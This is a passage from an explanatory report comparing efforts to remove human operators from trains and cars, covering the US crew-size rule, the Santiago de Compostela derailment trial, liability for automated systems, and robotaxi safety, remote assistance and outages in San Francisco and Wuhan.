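| Regional or short-line railway that had run one-person trains for at least two years before June 2024 | Notify the FRA and adopt safety rules. It may continue to carry hazardous materials. |
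| Regional or short-line railway starting one-person trains without hazardous materials | Notify the FRA and adopt safety rules. |
| Class I railway, or any railway starting to carry hazardous materials with one person | Get special approval by showing that the operation is as safe as, or safer than, a two-person crew. |

Railways using the first two routes must also fit an alerter, which brakes the train if the engineer stops responding. For special approval, a railway must submit a detailed risk assessment, which the FRA publishes for 60 days of public comment. The agency normally decides within 120 days, and an approved railway must report its safety data every year.

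The FRA originally proposed to ban one-person crews from carrying hazardous materials, the issue that started the dispute, but it dropped the ban. As a result, a regional railway that had been running one-person oil trains for more than two years when the rule took effect can keep running them if it notifies the agency.

### What the unions say the second person does

The unions argue for a second crew member mainly because things can go wrong far from help. American freight trains can be nearly three miles long, and walking the length of one takes about an hour. If a coupler breaks near the back, the conductor can go and inspect it while the engineer stays with the locomotive. A lone engineer would have to leave the controls to inspect it.

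Supporters of the rule gave the FRA many examples from experience. In one, a stopped train blocked an ambulance at a crossing. With two crew members, one can separate the cars to open the road while the other moves the front part of the train. A firefighters' union worried that a lone crew member might fail to tell emergency crews what a damaged train was carrying. A former engineer described sounding the horn and bell at a small child on the track, who did not move. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive, and the child finally saw the danger.

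Others said that two people can keep each other awake, catch each other's mistakes, and help if one becomes ill. An alerter can stop a train whose engineer has collapsed, but it cannot give first aid or detect that a tired engineer has misread an instruction.

As with London's tunnels, the argument for a second crew member is strongest once the train has stopped. The unions also have an interest in the outcome, since cutting crews from two people to one would eliminate about half the jobs on board. SMART-TD (2025), the union that represents most conductors, said its lawyer had told the court that members' safety is "not up for negotiation". Under a federal minimum, a railway cannot negotiate a smaller crew.

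### Why the railways think one person is enough

The railways rely mainly on positive train control (PTC), the American form of automatic train protection. Congress required it in 2008, weeks after a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. On most freight lines, a computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position by satellite and receives signals and speed limits by radio. It warns the engineer before braking the train. The main railways finished installing PTC at the end of 2020.

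PTC is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through points set the wrong way. A conductor might also prevent these accidents, so the railways can reasonably say that PTC has taken over part of the conductor's job. But the FRA identified eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC does not perform, and noted that the system has outages and faults. PTC would not have stopped the train at Lac-Mégantic, where all the locomotives were switched off.

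Railways also point to Europe, where most freight trains have one driver. This shows that one person can run a freight train safely under some conditions. But European freight trains are rarely much longer than 740 metres, so a driver can inspect the train in minutes, and help is usually closer than in Wyoming or Nevada.

Union Pacific, one of the largest railways, has proposed moving conductors from trains to trucks, so that one conductor could cover several trains in an area. A conductor in a truck might reach the back of a three-mile train faster than one walking from the locomotive. RATP's mobile teams on Line 1 in Paris do similar work. The idea would work less well in mountains without roads, or in a storm that stopped several trains at once.

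The railways also make an economic argument. According to a study that the AAR gave the FRA in 2022, automation might give trucking companies an advantage in labour costs. If trucks no longer needed drivers but trains still had to carry two people, freight would move to the roads. This is a reasonable business concern, and it could become a safety concern too, because more trucks would mean more road accidents. But it does not show that a one-person crew is as safe as a two-person crew.

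### What the evidence shows about crew size

Nobody has shown whether two-person crews have fewer accidents than one-person crews. When the FRA proposed its first rule in 2016, it acknowledged having no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on the question. In 2019 it cited this lack of data as a reason for withdrawing the proposal, and added that it knew of no accident with a one-person crew that a second person could have prevented. In 2024 it described the benefits of its new rule only in words, because it didn't have enough data to put a monetary value on them.

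Part of the problem is that the FRA's accident form recorded how many crew members were on a train but not how many were in the cab controlling it. After a passenger train derailed in Pennsylvania in 2015, the NTSB recommended adding the second number and using the data to assess crew-size rules. Better forms would help, but comparing one-person and two-person crews would still be unfair because the one-person trains run on smaller railways, where trains are generally shorter and slower. A low accident rate there might have little to do with the crew.

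The FRA instead relied on six research reports about how crews work. They describe the engineer and conductor as a team that thinks together, and discuss fatigue and the extra attention that new technology requires. The reports give good reasons to check what the second person does before removing that person, but none compared accident rates by crew size, so they cannot be used to estimate how many accidents would follow.

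The agency also cited a rise of more than 40% between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human error. This is weak support for the rule. All Class I main-line trains already had at least two people on board, so most of the increase must have happened on railways that normally use two-person crews. The increase may show that railways need to do something about human error, but it does not show that a second person prevents such error.

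Casselton, North Dakota, is better evidence. In December 2013 an oil train hit a derailed grain train there and caught fire. The crews, two people on one train and three on the other, did not prevent the collision, but their actions afterwards helped keep the fire under control. The FRA cited this in 2016 in arguing for two-person crews, then said in 2019 that one person with a well-planned emergency procedure could have done the same. A procedure helps, but one person cannot move tank cars away from a fire and guide the locomotive from the ground at the same time.

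#### How the judges treated the missing data

The two judges in the majority held that the FRA did not need conclusive statistics. Serious rail accidents are rare, and waiting for enough of them to settle the question would defeat the purpose of a safety rule. The judges quoted an earlier ruling that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, thought the agency had reversed its 2019 conclusion on largely the same evidence without explaining why.

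Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. The majority asked whether the FRA could act while uncertain, and the law gives it wide discretion to do so. Branch asked what had changed since 2019, and the FRA's answers were poor. For example, its evidence that trains were getting longer came from a study of data up to 2017.

Branch was also right about the costs. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork and alerters. It left out the wages that railways could have saved with smaller crews, reasoning that the big railways already used two people and so would pay nothing extra. But the rule can do much for safety on their lines only if it stops them from changing to one-person crews, and in that case they lose those savings. The agency could not consistently claim that benefit and count none of the cost.

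### What the rule does to automation

The rule restricts how far a railway may cut its crews, but it does not restrict automation. Many American locomotives already have software that controls power and braking to save fuel, and a railway could automate up to GoA2 with two people in the cab. It would have less reason to pay for that automation, however, because the largest savings come from removing staff. The FRA itself argued in 2019 that a two-person rule would hold back automation that could reduce human error.

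Railways can reduce the crew to one with special approval, but they call its standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The court rejected this claim as speculation. British and Japanese regulators set a similar standard, but proving that an operation meets the FRA's is difficult. A Class I railway cannot collect data from its own one-person trains until the FRA lets it run some, and the FRA may not be satisfied without such data. Limited trials on quiet lines could provide it, especially because successful applicants must send the FRA annual safety reports.

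None of these routes allows a freight train with nobody on board. A railway that wanted to copy Rio Tinto's driverless trains on an American main line would probably need a waiver of the rule, which the FRA can grant if it considers the waiver safe and in the public interest. The railway would also have to renegotiate its union contracts. In Paris, RATP could offer drivers other jobs and then remove them from the trains, but an American railway that reached a similar agreement with its workers would still need the FRA's permission.

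#### Freight cars that drive themselves

Some companies have started with vehicles that look little like a conventional train. Intramotev, based in St. Louis, makes battery-powered freight cars called TugVolts, which can move alone, pull other cars or travel in an ordinary train. It has worked with the railway operators R. J. Corman and Watco at sites outside federal regulation, such as loops of track at mines and factories.

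The first federally regulated use of autonomous rail cars will be in Columbia, Missouri, according to Progressive Railroading's *Intramotev to develop first federally regulated case for autonomous rail cars* (2026). The city owns a small freight railway and will use a $16 million federal grant to run Intramotev's autonomous cars, called TugVolts, to move cars around its terminal. In early 2025, the FRA allowed another company, Parallel Systems, to test its own self-propelled cars in stages on two short railways in Georgia.

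Removing the crew makes small vehicles affordable, as it did with Lille's two-car metro trains. Instead of combining freight cars into long trains, railways could send a few whenever a customer needed them and compete with trucks for short trips. A short vehicle also stops sooner, blocks a crossing for less time and is easier to inspect after a breakdown. But it would still encounter road traffic and pedestrians at crossings, and on a busy main line it would take up space that a long train could use to carry far more freight.

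## Santiago de Compostela: who is held responsible for a crash

On 24 July 2013, an express train from Madrid derailed on a curve outside Santiago de Compostela, in north-west Spain. It entered the curve at 191 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h. The trial court counted 79 deaths. A qualified driver was in the cab, but no equipment on the train or the track would have slowed the train if he didn't brake. The driver is the only person whose conviction for the crash still stands.

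### The curve and the phone call

The line had opened in December 2011. Trains ran at about 200 km/h for some 80 km, then had to slow to 80 km/h for the curve at Angrois. The investigating court, Juzgado de Instrucción n.º 3 de Santiago de Compostela (2018), reconstructed the last two minutes from the train's recorders.

The driver, Francisco José Garzón, had worked the line 59 times. At 20:39:15 he answered a call on his work phone from the conductor. According to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024), the conductor wanted the train to use a different track at a later station, where a group of passengers was getting off. They talked for 100 seconds, while the train covered 5.5 km. Garzón normally began braking near a signal 3.6 km before the curve, but he passed it 43 seconds into the call without braking. The signal was green because the track ahead was clear, and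 it gave no warning of the curve.

Just after the call ended, Garzón realised where he was and applied the emergency brake, about 350 metres from the curve. At a deceleration of 1 metre per second every second, close to the train's actual rate before it derailed, it needed about 1.2 km to slow to the 80 km/h limit. He would have had to brake about 16 seconds earlier to meet that limit, though braking slightly less early might still have kept the train on the rails.

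The train was using ASFA, an older Spanish protection system. On this line, ASFA would stop a train that exceeded 200 km/h or passed a red signal, and Garzón did neither. The lineside sign for the lower limit did not help either. It was 43 metres past the point where the limit began, according to measurements in CIAF's *Informe final sobre el accidente grave ferroviario nº 0054/2013* (2014), the official accident report. The rules allowed this placement.

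### Why ETCS did not stop the train

Most of the line had ETCS, but two decisions meant that it did not protect the curve.

The original design continued ETCS to km 88, beyond the curve, but a later change ended it near km 80, about 4 km before the curve. In June 2012, the train operator, Renfe, asked to switch off the ETCS equipment on this type of train. Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial*, explains that the equipment had been running out of memory and failing to read transponders, which stopped trains unexpectedly and made them late. Andrés Cortabitarte, director of traffic safety at Adif, the state company that manages the track, authorised the switch-off without a risk assessment. The switch-off was supposed to last a month but was still in force at the time of the crash.

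ETCS would almost certainly have prevented the derailment if it had been working on the train and had covered the curve. Switching on the train's equipment alone might not have been enough. ETCS normally requires drivers to acknowledge that they are leaving its area, and brakes if they don't. Garzón would have had to do this about ten seconds before his usual braking point, which might have reminded him to slow down. But people can press a button out of habit while talking, and he had acknowledged a gap in the power supply that way around the start of the call.

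The contractors warned in their risk analysis that ASFA alone would leave responsibility entirely with the driver, as Crónica Económica reports from the 2024 judgment. The signalling system's safety case "exported" this risk, which means it assigned a hazard that the equipment could not control to somebody else. It made the driver responsible for obeying the speed table and noted that ASFA would not supervise him. Exporting risk is normal engineering practice, but it works only if the recipient can manage the risk. The investigating court found no sign that the independent assessor had checked whether Adif understood and accepted the exported risks.

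Nor was the curve unusual. After the crash, Adif identified more than 300 places on its network with large drops in the permitted speed.

### Two convictions, then one

The investigating judge at first found only the driver responsible. The court's ruling, *Auto de 13 de enero de 2016*, reasoned that no rule had required ETCS and that its absence had not caused the crash. A higher court reopened the case in May 2016 after victims' families complained. Investigators looked at more than 20 people, but only Garzón and Cortabitarte stood trial.

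On 26 July 2024 Judge Elena Fernández Currás convicted both defendants of manslaughter and causing injury through gross negligence. She sentenced each to two and a half years in prison and barred them from their professions for four and a half years. She also awarded the victims €25 million, payable by the insurers of Renfe and Adif. IBTimes quotes her finding that the crash would not have happened if Garzón had been attentive, or "if measures had been taken to control the speed of the train".

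In her judgment, the judge counted 79 deaths and 143 injured, though many reports still give the death toll as 80. The eightieth person died 73 days after the crash. The judge attributed that death to a serious illness, so she counted the passenger among the injured. The passenger's family nevertheless receives compensation.

On 23 January 2026 the provincial court in A Coruña acquitted Cortabitarte by two votes to one and upheld Garzón's sentence. According to Bustos, the majority gave three main reasons:

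- No Spanish or EU rule at the time clearly required an extra risk study, so Cortabitarte had not broken a duty by omitting one.
- The prosecution had to prove with near certainty that a study would have led to ETCS protection and prevented the crash, and it had not.
- The court had to judge his decisions by what people knew in 2011, without the benefit of hindsight.

The dissenting judge, Marta Canales Gantes, thought European railway standards did require a risk assessment before the line opened. In her view, omitting it placed the whole burden on the driver. She also pointed out that Cortabitarte had signed the line's safety certificate without checking that it complied.

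The ruling is final. It upheld Renfe's civil liability and increased some victims' compensation, so Renfe's insurer, QBE, owes more than €22 million (Bustos, *Court clears Adif ex-safety chief in Angrois crash*, 2026). In September 2026, more than thirteen years after the crash, a court gave QBE a month to pay what it still owed (El Salto, *El Tribunal de Instancia de Santiago comienza la ejecución de la sentencia*, 2026).

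Garzón may not go to prison. In September a judge supported a partial pardon (RTVE, *La jueza informa a favor del indulto "parcial" al maquinista de Alvia*, 2026), and in October the court suspended his sentence until the government decides on the pardon (González, *La jueza frena el ingreso en prisión del maquinista del Alvia*, 2026). Even the president of the victims' platform, who criticised the acquittal, has said that he personally thinks Garzón should not be jailed (Praza Pública, *Cando o Estado orixina as traxedias pon todos os aparatos de poder*, 2026).

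### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this pattern of blame a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on operators who had only partial control over a complex automatic system and poor information about what it was doing.

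Some of the Santiago case fits well. The safety documents assigned the risk to the driver before the first train ran. In *Dúas xuízas dan a última palabra sobre Angrois* (2026), the news site Praza Pública reports that both of Spain's main parties focused on him from the start, and attributes this to fear for the image of Spanish high-speed rail. State lawyers wanted only him to stand trial. The public prosecutors sought Cortabitarte's conviction until late in the trial, then supported acquittal.

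But Garzón had more control than the operators in Elish's examples. He was driving by hand, knew the line, and could have braked or ended the call at any time, and no machine gave him false information. It is reasonable to hold him partly responsible, but it was wrong to blame only him. The operator at Fort Totten fits Elish's idea better, because her train accelerated on a false signal and she had only seconds to notice.

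The 2024 verdict also shows that courts do not always blame only the person closest to the accident. Nine judges at various stages of the case thought the courts should consider whether people other than the driver were responsible, and one of them convicted a manager. In the Lac-Mégantic trial, the jury convicted nobody.

The acquittal in 2026 seems to have more to do with the difficulty of proving a manager's mistake than with a wish to protect the railway. A driver's mistake leaves good evidence, such as a speed recording, a phone call and a limit he plainly exceeded, but a manager's mistake is often an omission, such as a study that was never done. To convict the manager, a court must decide that the study was compulsory and then work out what would have happened if it had been done. Criminal law demands strong proof for good reasons, but this makes it much easier to convict the person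 at the controls than the people who designed the job.

Several judges also complained that the "fragmentation" of Adif and the railway rules made it hard to establish who was responsible, according to Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026). Spanish law does not allow prosecutors to charge a company with negligent homicide, so they had to charge an individual. Britain has an offence of corporate manslaughter for organisations whose senior managers run them with gross disregard for safety. Such an offence would suit a case like this better, although taxpayers largely pay any fine on a state-owned railway.

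### What changes when there is no driver

Removing the driver makes little difference to who compensates passengers after a crash, because they would still claim against the train operator. An operator is already responsible for its drivers' negligence, which is why Renfe's insurer is paying for Garzón's mistake. EU rules on rail passengers' rights also make the operator liable for passengers' deaths and injuries in a railway accident even without proof of fault, with limited exceptions.

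#### Controllers, managers and certifiers

Criminal responsibility changes more, because with no driver to prosecute, investigators would look at controllers, maintenance staff, managers and the engineers who certified the system. The nearest human would often be in the control room. In October 2026 a collision at Urda, in the province of Toledo, killed 69 people. The transport minister soon pointed to an "inexplicable" order from the control centre, which had told a train to continue at normal speed after a technical fault. The train hit another standing on the same track. Those trains had drivers, and the investigation had barely begun, but an accident on a driverless line could easily draw the same reaction. Praza Pública's *De Angrois a Urda* (2026) points out that the equipment on high-speed lines stops trains when it detects a problem, and the danger rises when people then have to get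 them moving again. The Pilbara collision may have started the same way.

Cortabitarte's appeal shows that managers and certifiers would be harder to convict unless the rules define their duties precisely. A regulator could require a named person to assess the risk before anyone switches off a protection system, and set an expiry date for any temporary switch-off. At Santiago, such a rule would have forced Adif to reconsider the ETCS decision after a month, and would have given the appeal court a precise definition of the duty. It would probably also prevent more accidents than the threat of prison.

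#### Manufacturers and software

The manufacturer is more likely to be held responsible when software makes decisions that a driver used to make. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a remote server. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, under which software's status as a product was disputed.

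Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely. The manufacturer remains responsible for software updates under its control. A company that substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's involvement can become liable as a manufacturer, which matters to any railway converting old trains.

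If a driverless train fails to recognise a person on a crossing and injures them, that person could sue the maker of the detection software without finding the programmer's mistake. They would still face the question of what people are entitled to expect from a detector, since even a good driver often cannot stop in time. The maker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that EU countries may restrict.

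The directive would have done little for the Santiago victims. The faulty ETCS equipment had been switched off for a year, and the harm came from two railway companies' decisions to run trains without it.

### Does liability keep drivers in the cab?

Liability has not generally prevented driverless trains. Unattended metros have been running since the 1980s, and their operators insure them and pay when something goes wrong. When TfL explained why it would keep staff on its trains, it cited tunnels and cost rather than liability. Damages are also small compared with the cost of automation. The €25 million awarded in 2024 for one of Spain's worst train crashes is about 4% of what RATP spent converting Line 1. A very small railway is more vulnerable, with or without a driver, because one accident could cost more than its insurance covers and bankrupt it, as happened after Lac-Mégantic.

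More companies have a part in each accident on a shared main line than on a metro or Rio Tinto's railway. At Santiago, Renfe asked for the switch-off, Adif approved it, contractors had designed the signalling, and an engineering company had assessed it. A driverless train would add suppliers of digital maps, sensors and driving software.

Passengers have some protection from this complexity. Under the EU rules, a train operator cannot avoid paying by blaming another company that uses the same track, and it is responsible for the infrastructure manager as it would be for its own contractor. It can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under the new directive, a company or insurer that has compensated a victim can take over that person's claim against a manufacturer. People outside the train, such as motorists at a crossing, depend more on national law, which varies.

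The harder problem is how the companies divide the costs afterwards. Today that depends roughly on whether the driver was at fault. If he ignores a speed limit, his employer pays, and if the track is defective, its owner pays. Automation makes fault harder to assign, because a train may take its speed limit from the infrastructure manager's data, its position from one supplier's software, and its braking commands from another's. If it then enters a curve too fast, each company can blame the others. To settle the dispute, they would need shared access to the recordings, contracts that specify who is liable for each piece of data, and insurers willing to cover faults that could affect a whole fleet.

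All of that costs money and takes time to negotiate, which gives a cautious company one more reason to wait. But companies that share a railway already settle claims against one another, and they could extend those arrangements. Safety approval looks like a much larger obstacle on open lines. The missing data on obstacle detection will also make it hard for insurers to price the risk.

Personal liability may be a stronger deterrent than the compensation bill. Cortabitarte spent more than eight years as a suspect or defendant before his acquittal. A manager who has to sign the certificate for a country's first driverless main-line train will know that, and may find it legally safer to keep a driver in the cab. At Santiago, though, people accepted a curve with no automatic protection partly because trains had a driver.

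## Robotaxis: removing the driver on open roads

Railways have mostly removed drivers where they could keep other traffic off the track. On city streets, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can appear in front of a car at any moment, yet robotaxis carry paying passengers there every day with nobody at the wheel. They are the strongest evidence that a vehicle can run without a driver outside a closed environment.

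### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator. Adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought it to 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

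Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Each car stays inside a service area with fixed boundaries. The company enlarges these areas in steps, and in late October it announced it would add nearly 250 square miles in five places (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

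In China, Baidu's Apollo Go competes with WeRide, Pony.ai and others. Apollo Go operates or tests in 30 cities worldwide and drove about 34 million km autonomously in the third quarter of 2026, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Waymo's pace in February was already enough to cover that distance in about five weeks.

### How robotaxi crashes compare with human ones

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rate with the rate for human drivers in the same areas, based on police records and excluding freeways. It adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.

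The table shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts and treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
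| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles. The biggest improvement was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles fell by 96%, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

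Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, has criticised these comparisons. One of its objections, reported by The Verge Today, is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there may be nobody inside to get hurt. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. But empty seats cannot explain why the cars injure so many fewer pedestrians and cyclists.

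The group also points out that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. This objection is weaker for injuries, because the difference between 183 crashes and the expected 1,024 is far too large to be chance. It is a good objection for deaths, because at the national rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only three or four over Waymo's whole distance.

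The human rate also includes drunk or tired drivers and old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. Even with these limits, Waymo's evidence is much better than any available for driverless trains on open lines.

### Why the road was easier than the railway

A car braking hard from 30 mph on a dry road stops in about 13 metres. A train typically needs about 90 metres from the same speed, and main-line trains usually go much faster. A robotaxi in a city can therefore prevent many collisions by braking when it recognises a person a few dozen metres away, and it can also steer.

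Waymo also chooses where to drive, which lets it map the roads beforehand and avoid conditions it has not prepared for, though it still shares the streets with everyone else. None of the cities in its crash comparison has much snow, for example. A national railway cannot easily confine its trains to the stretches that suit the software.

Test miles are also easier to accumulate on roads. A company can put one car on a public road with a safety driver, then add a hundred more, without closing a line or disrupting a timetable. The Czech test train covered just over 3,000 km with passengers in one summer. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its fleet drives over four million miles a week, which means it covers the same distance in about five minutes. With so much driving, rare faults turn up sooner, and there are enough crashes to compare with the records police already keep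 of crashes by human drivers.

Investors have funded robotaxis in the hope of a very large market. Waymo raised $5 billion in debt in September 2026 alone. Like Rio Tinto, it owns the vehicles and collects the income, but it doesn't have to build or maintain the roads.

Waymo also had no drivers of its own to displace. The people who lose work drive for Uber, Lyft or taxi firms, so they cannot strike against Waymo or negotiate a settlement like the one in Paris. They can only pressure politicians. In San Francisco, ride-hail drivers and Teamsters union members have called for robotaxis to be removed, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One driver said she now had to work 12 hours a day to make ends meet.

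American law helped too. States decide who may drive, and several allowed cars without drivers early. Arizona's governor did so by executive order in 2018. California requires state permits, and in August 2023 it approved paid driverless service around the clock in San Francisco over the city's objections. Waymo uses its own procedures to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, whereas a European railway would need outside approval first.

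### Cruise's crash in October 2023

Waymo's main American rival used to be Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but also hit her before stopping. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

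Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. The car's software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over out of traffic, as it was programmed to do after that kind of impact. A camera on the car had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking, though the driver who hit her first fled.

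A train in this situation could have stayed where it was. A car stopped on a street blocks traffic and other vehicles may hit it, so Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to choose between staying still and pulling over. The correct choice depended on the type of crash, and if the car misclassified the crash, it had no safe state to fall back on.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after a crash like this. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Engineers could correct the software fault, and the company might have recovered if its managers had told regulators everything on the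 first day.

### What remote assistants control

Robotaxi companies still employ people to handle unusual situations. For example, if a Waymo car's software cannot determine with confidence how to get past a road closure, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers. The software then determines whether the car follows the advice. Assistants do not watch a car continuously, and they do not steer or brake. However, one specialist team in the United States, which deals with crashes and emergency crews, can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

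Other companies divide the work differently:

- Tesla's remote staff can take control and drive at up to 10 mph.
- Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can only give information or advice.
- Baidu and WeRide have remote operators who can drive the cars, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. According to Human Progress, a site that champions technological progress, Chinese regulators long required about one for every three cars, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since relaxed the requirement.

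These ratios would be more informative if companies disclosed how often their cars request help. All seven companies that answered questions for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to do so. Cruise said in November 2023 that its cars requested help every four to five miles. If Waymo's cars requested help that often, each assistant would have to answer about 68 requests an hour. Waymo's cars therefore probably either request help much less often or send requests that are very quick to answer.

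The car's ability to reject bad advice is also a limited safeguard. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information. A car requests help when its software has low confidence, so the software may also be poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

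Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city's supervisors that the cars coped with the early part of the blackout and that the difficulty grew as it continued into the evening (The Voice of San Francisco). With one assistant for every 43 cars, staff fall behind and a queue like this can form once the average car needs more than about 84 seconds of help an hour. That limit is easily met when one car reaches a strange road closure and the others are driving normally. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once, and every car that waits adds to the traffic around it.

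During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data cited by city officials (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems more likely that this figure counts stoppages, since one car could stop several times and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in all its cities two months later.

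People had to retrieve Waymo's cars manually at least 63 times. Waymo told the state regulator in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). SFCTA counts at least three such instances. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. None of these incidents appear in the crash statistics, which count only collisions.

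Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). The software did contribute, though, because Waymo had programmed the cars to request confirmations, which the company says it introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small. Waymo has since given the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

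When its human assistants were overloaded, Waymo responded partly by making its cars rely on them less. That was probably right in this case. The cars were already crossing most dark traffic signals successfully, and hiring enough assistants for the worst evening of the year would mean paying most of them to sit idle on other days. But the new software solves only the problem Waymo has already seen. An earthquake could knock out the signals, block the streets and bring down the phone network at the same time. A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society has called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed assistants and lost communications.

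#### When cars lose contact in Wuhan

Lost communications seem to have caused a similar failure in China three months later. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred Apollo Go cars stopped on roads in Wuhan, some on elevated highways. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

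A commentary on the news portal ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), gives a more specific explanation. The cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers and stopped where they were, as programmed. Other drivers rear-ended some of them. Baidu had still not published a cause in September, when FintecDaily (2026) reported that service had quietly resumed in the outer districts. If the commentary is right, a hundred cars stopped together in fast traffic because their designers considered stopping safe.

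Beijing suspended new approvals for robotaxis and resumed them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to handle the situation with its own equipment when the connection is unstable or remote help fails. The rule is sensible because a company cannot rely on remote staff to handle a failure that also cuts them off from the car.

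### Who does the driver's work now

Robotaxi companies have removed the human driver. In February, Waymo's cars covered about 340 miles for every hour that a remote assistant worked. A taxi driver in city traffic might cover 10 to 15 miles in an hour, so each assistant supports cars doing the work of more than twenty drivers. The assistants answer questions without watching the road, so they are not driving the cars remotely.

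Much as on unattended metros, other people now handle the problems a driver would have dealt with. Remote staff, about half of whom work in the Philippines, handle some of them, and crews collect stranded cars. A metro operator generally sends its own employees to a stopped train, but Waymo also relies on police and firefighters. It says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. On the night of the power cut, first responders moved at least two of the cars.

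First responders' help keeps Waymo's costs down at public expense. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco officials said that moving disabled robotaxis was not the city's job, and Waymo's representatives accepted that the company relied on first responders too much. The representatives would not say how many remote staff Waymo has for each car on the road, or when it would have enough people to respond faster.

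## Human supervision of AI agents compared with rail

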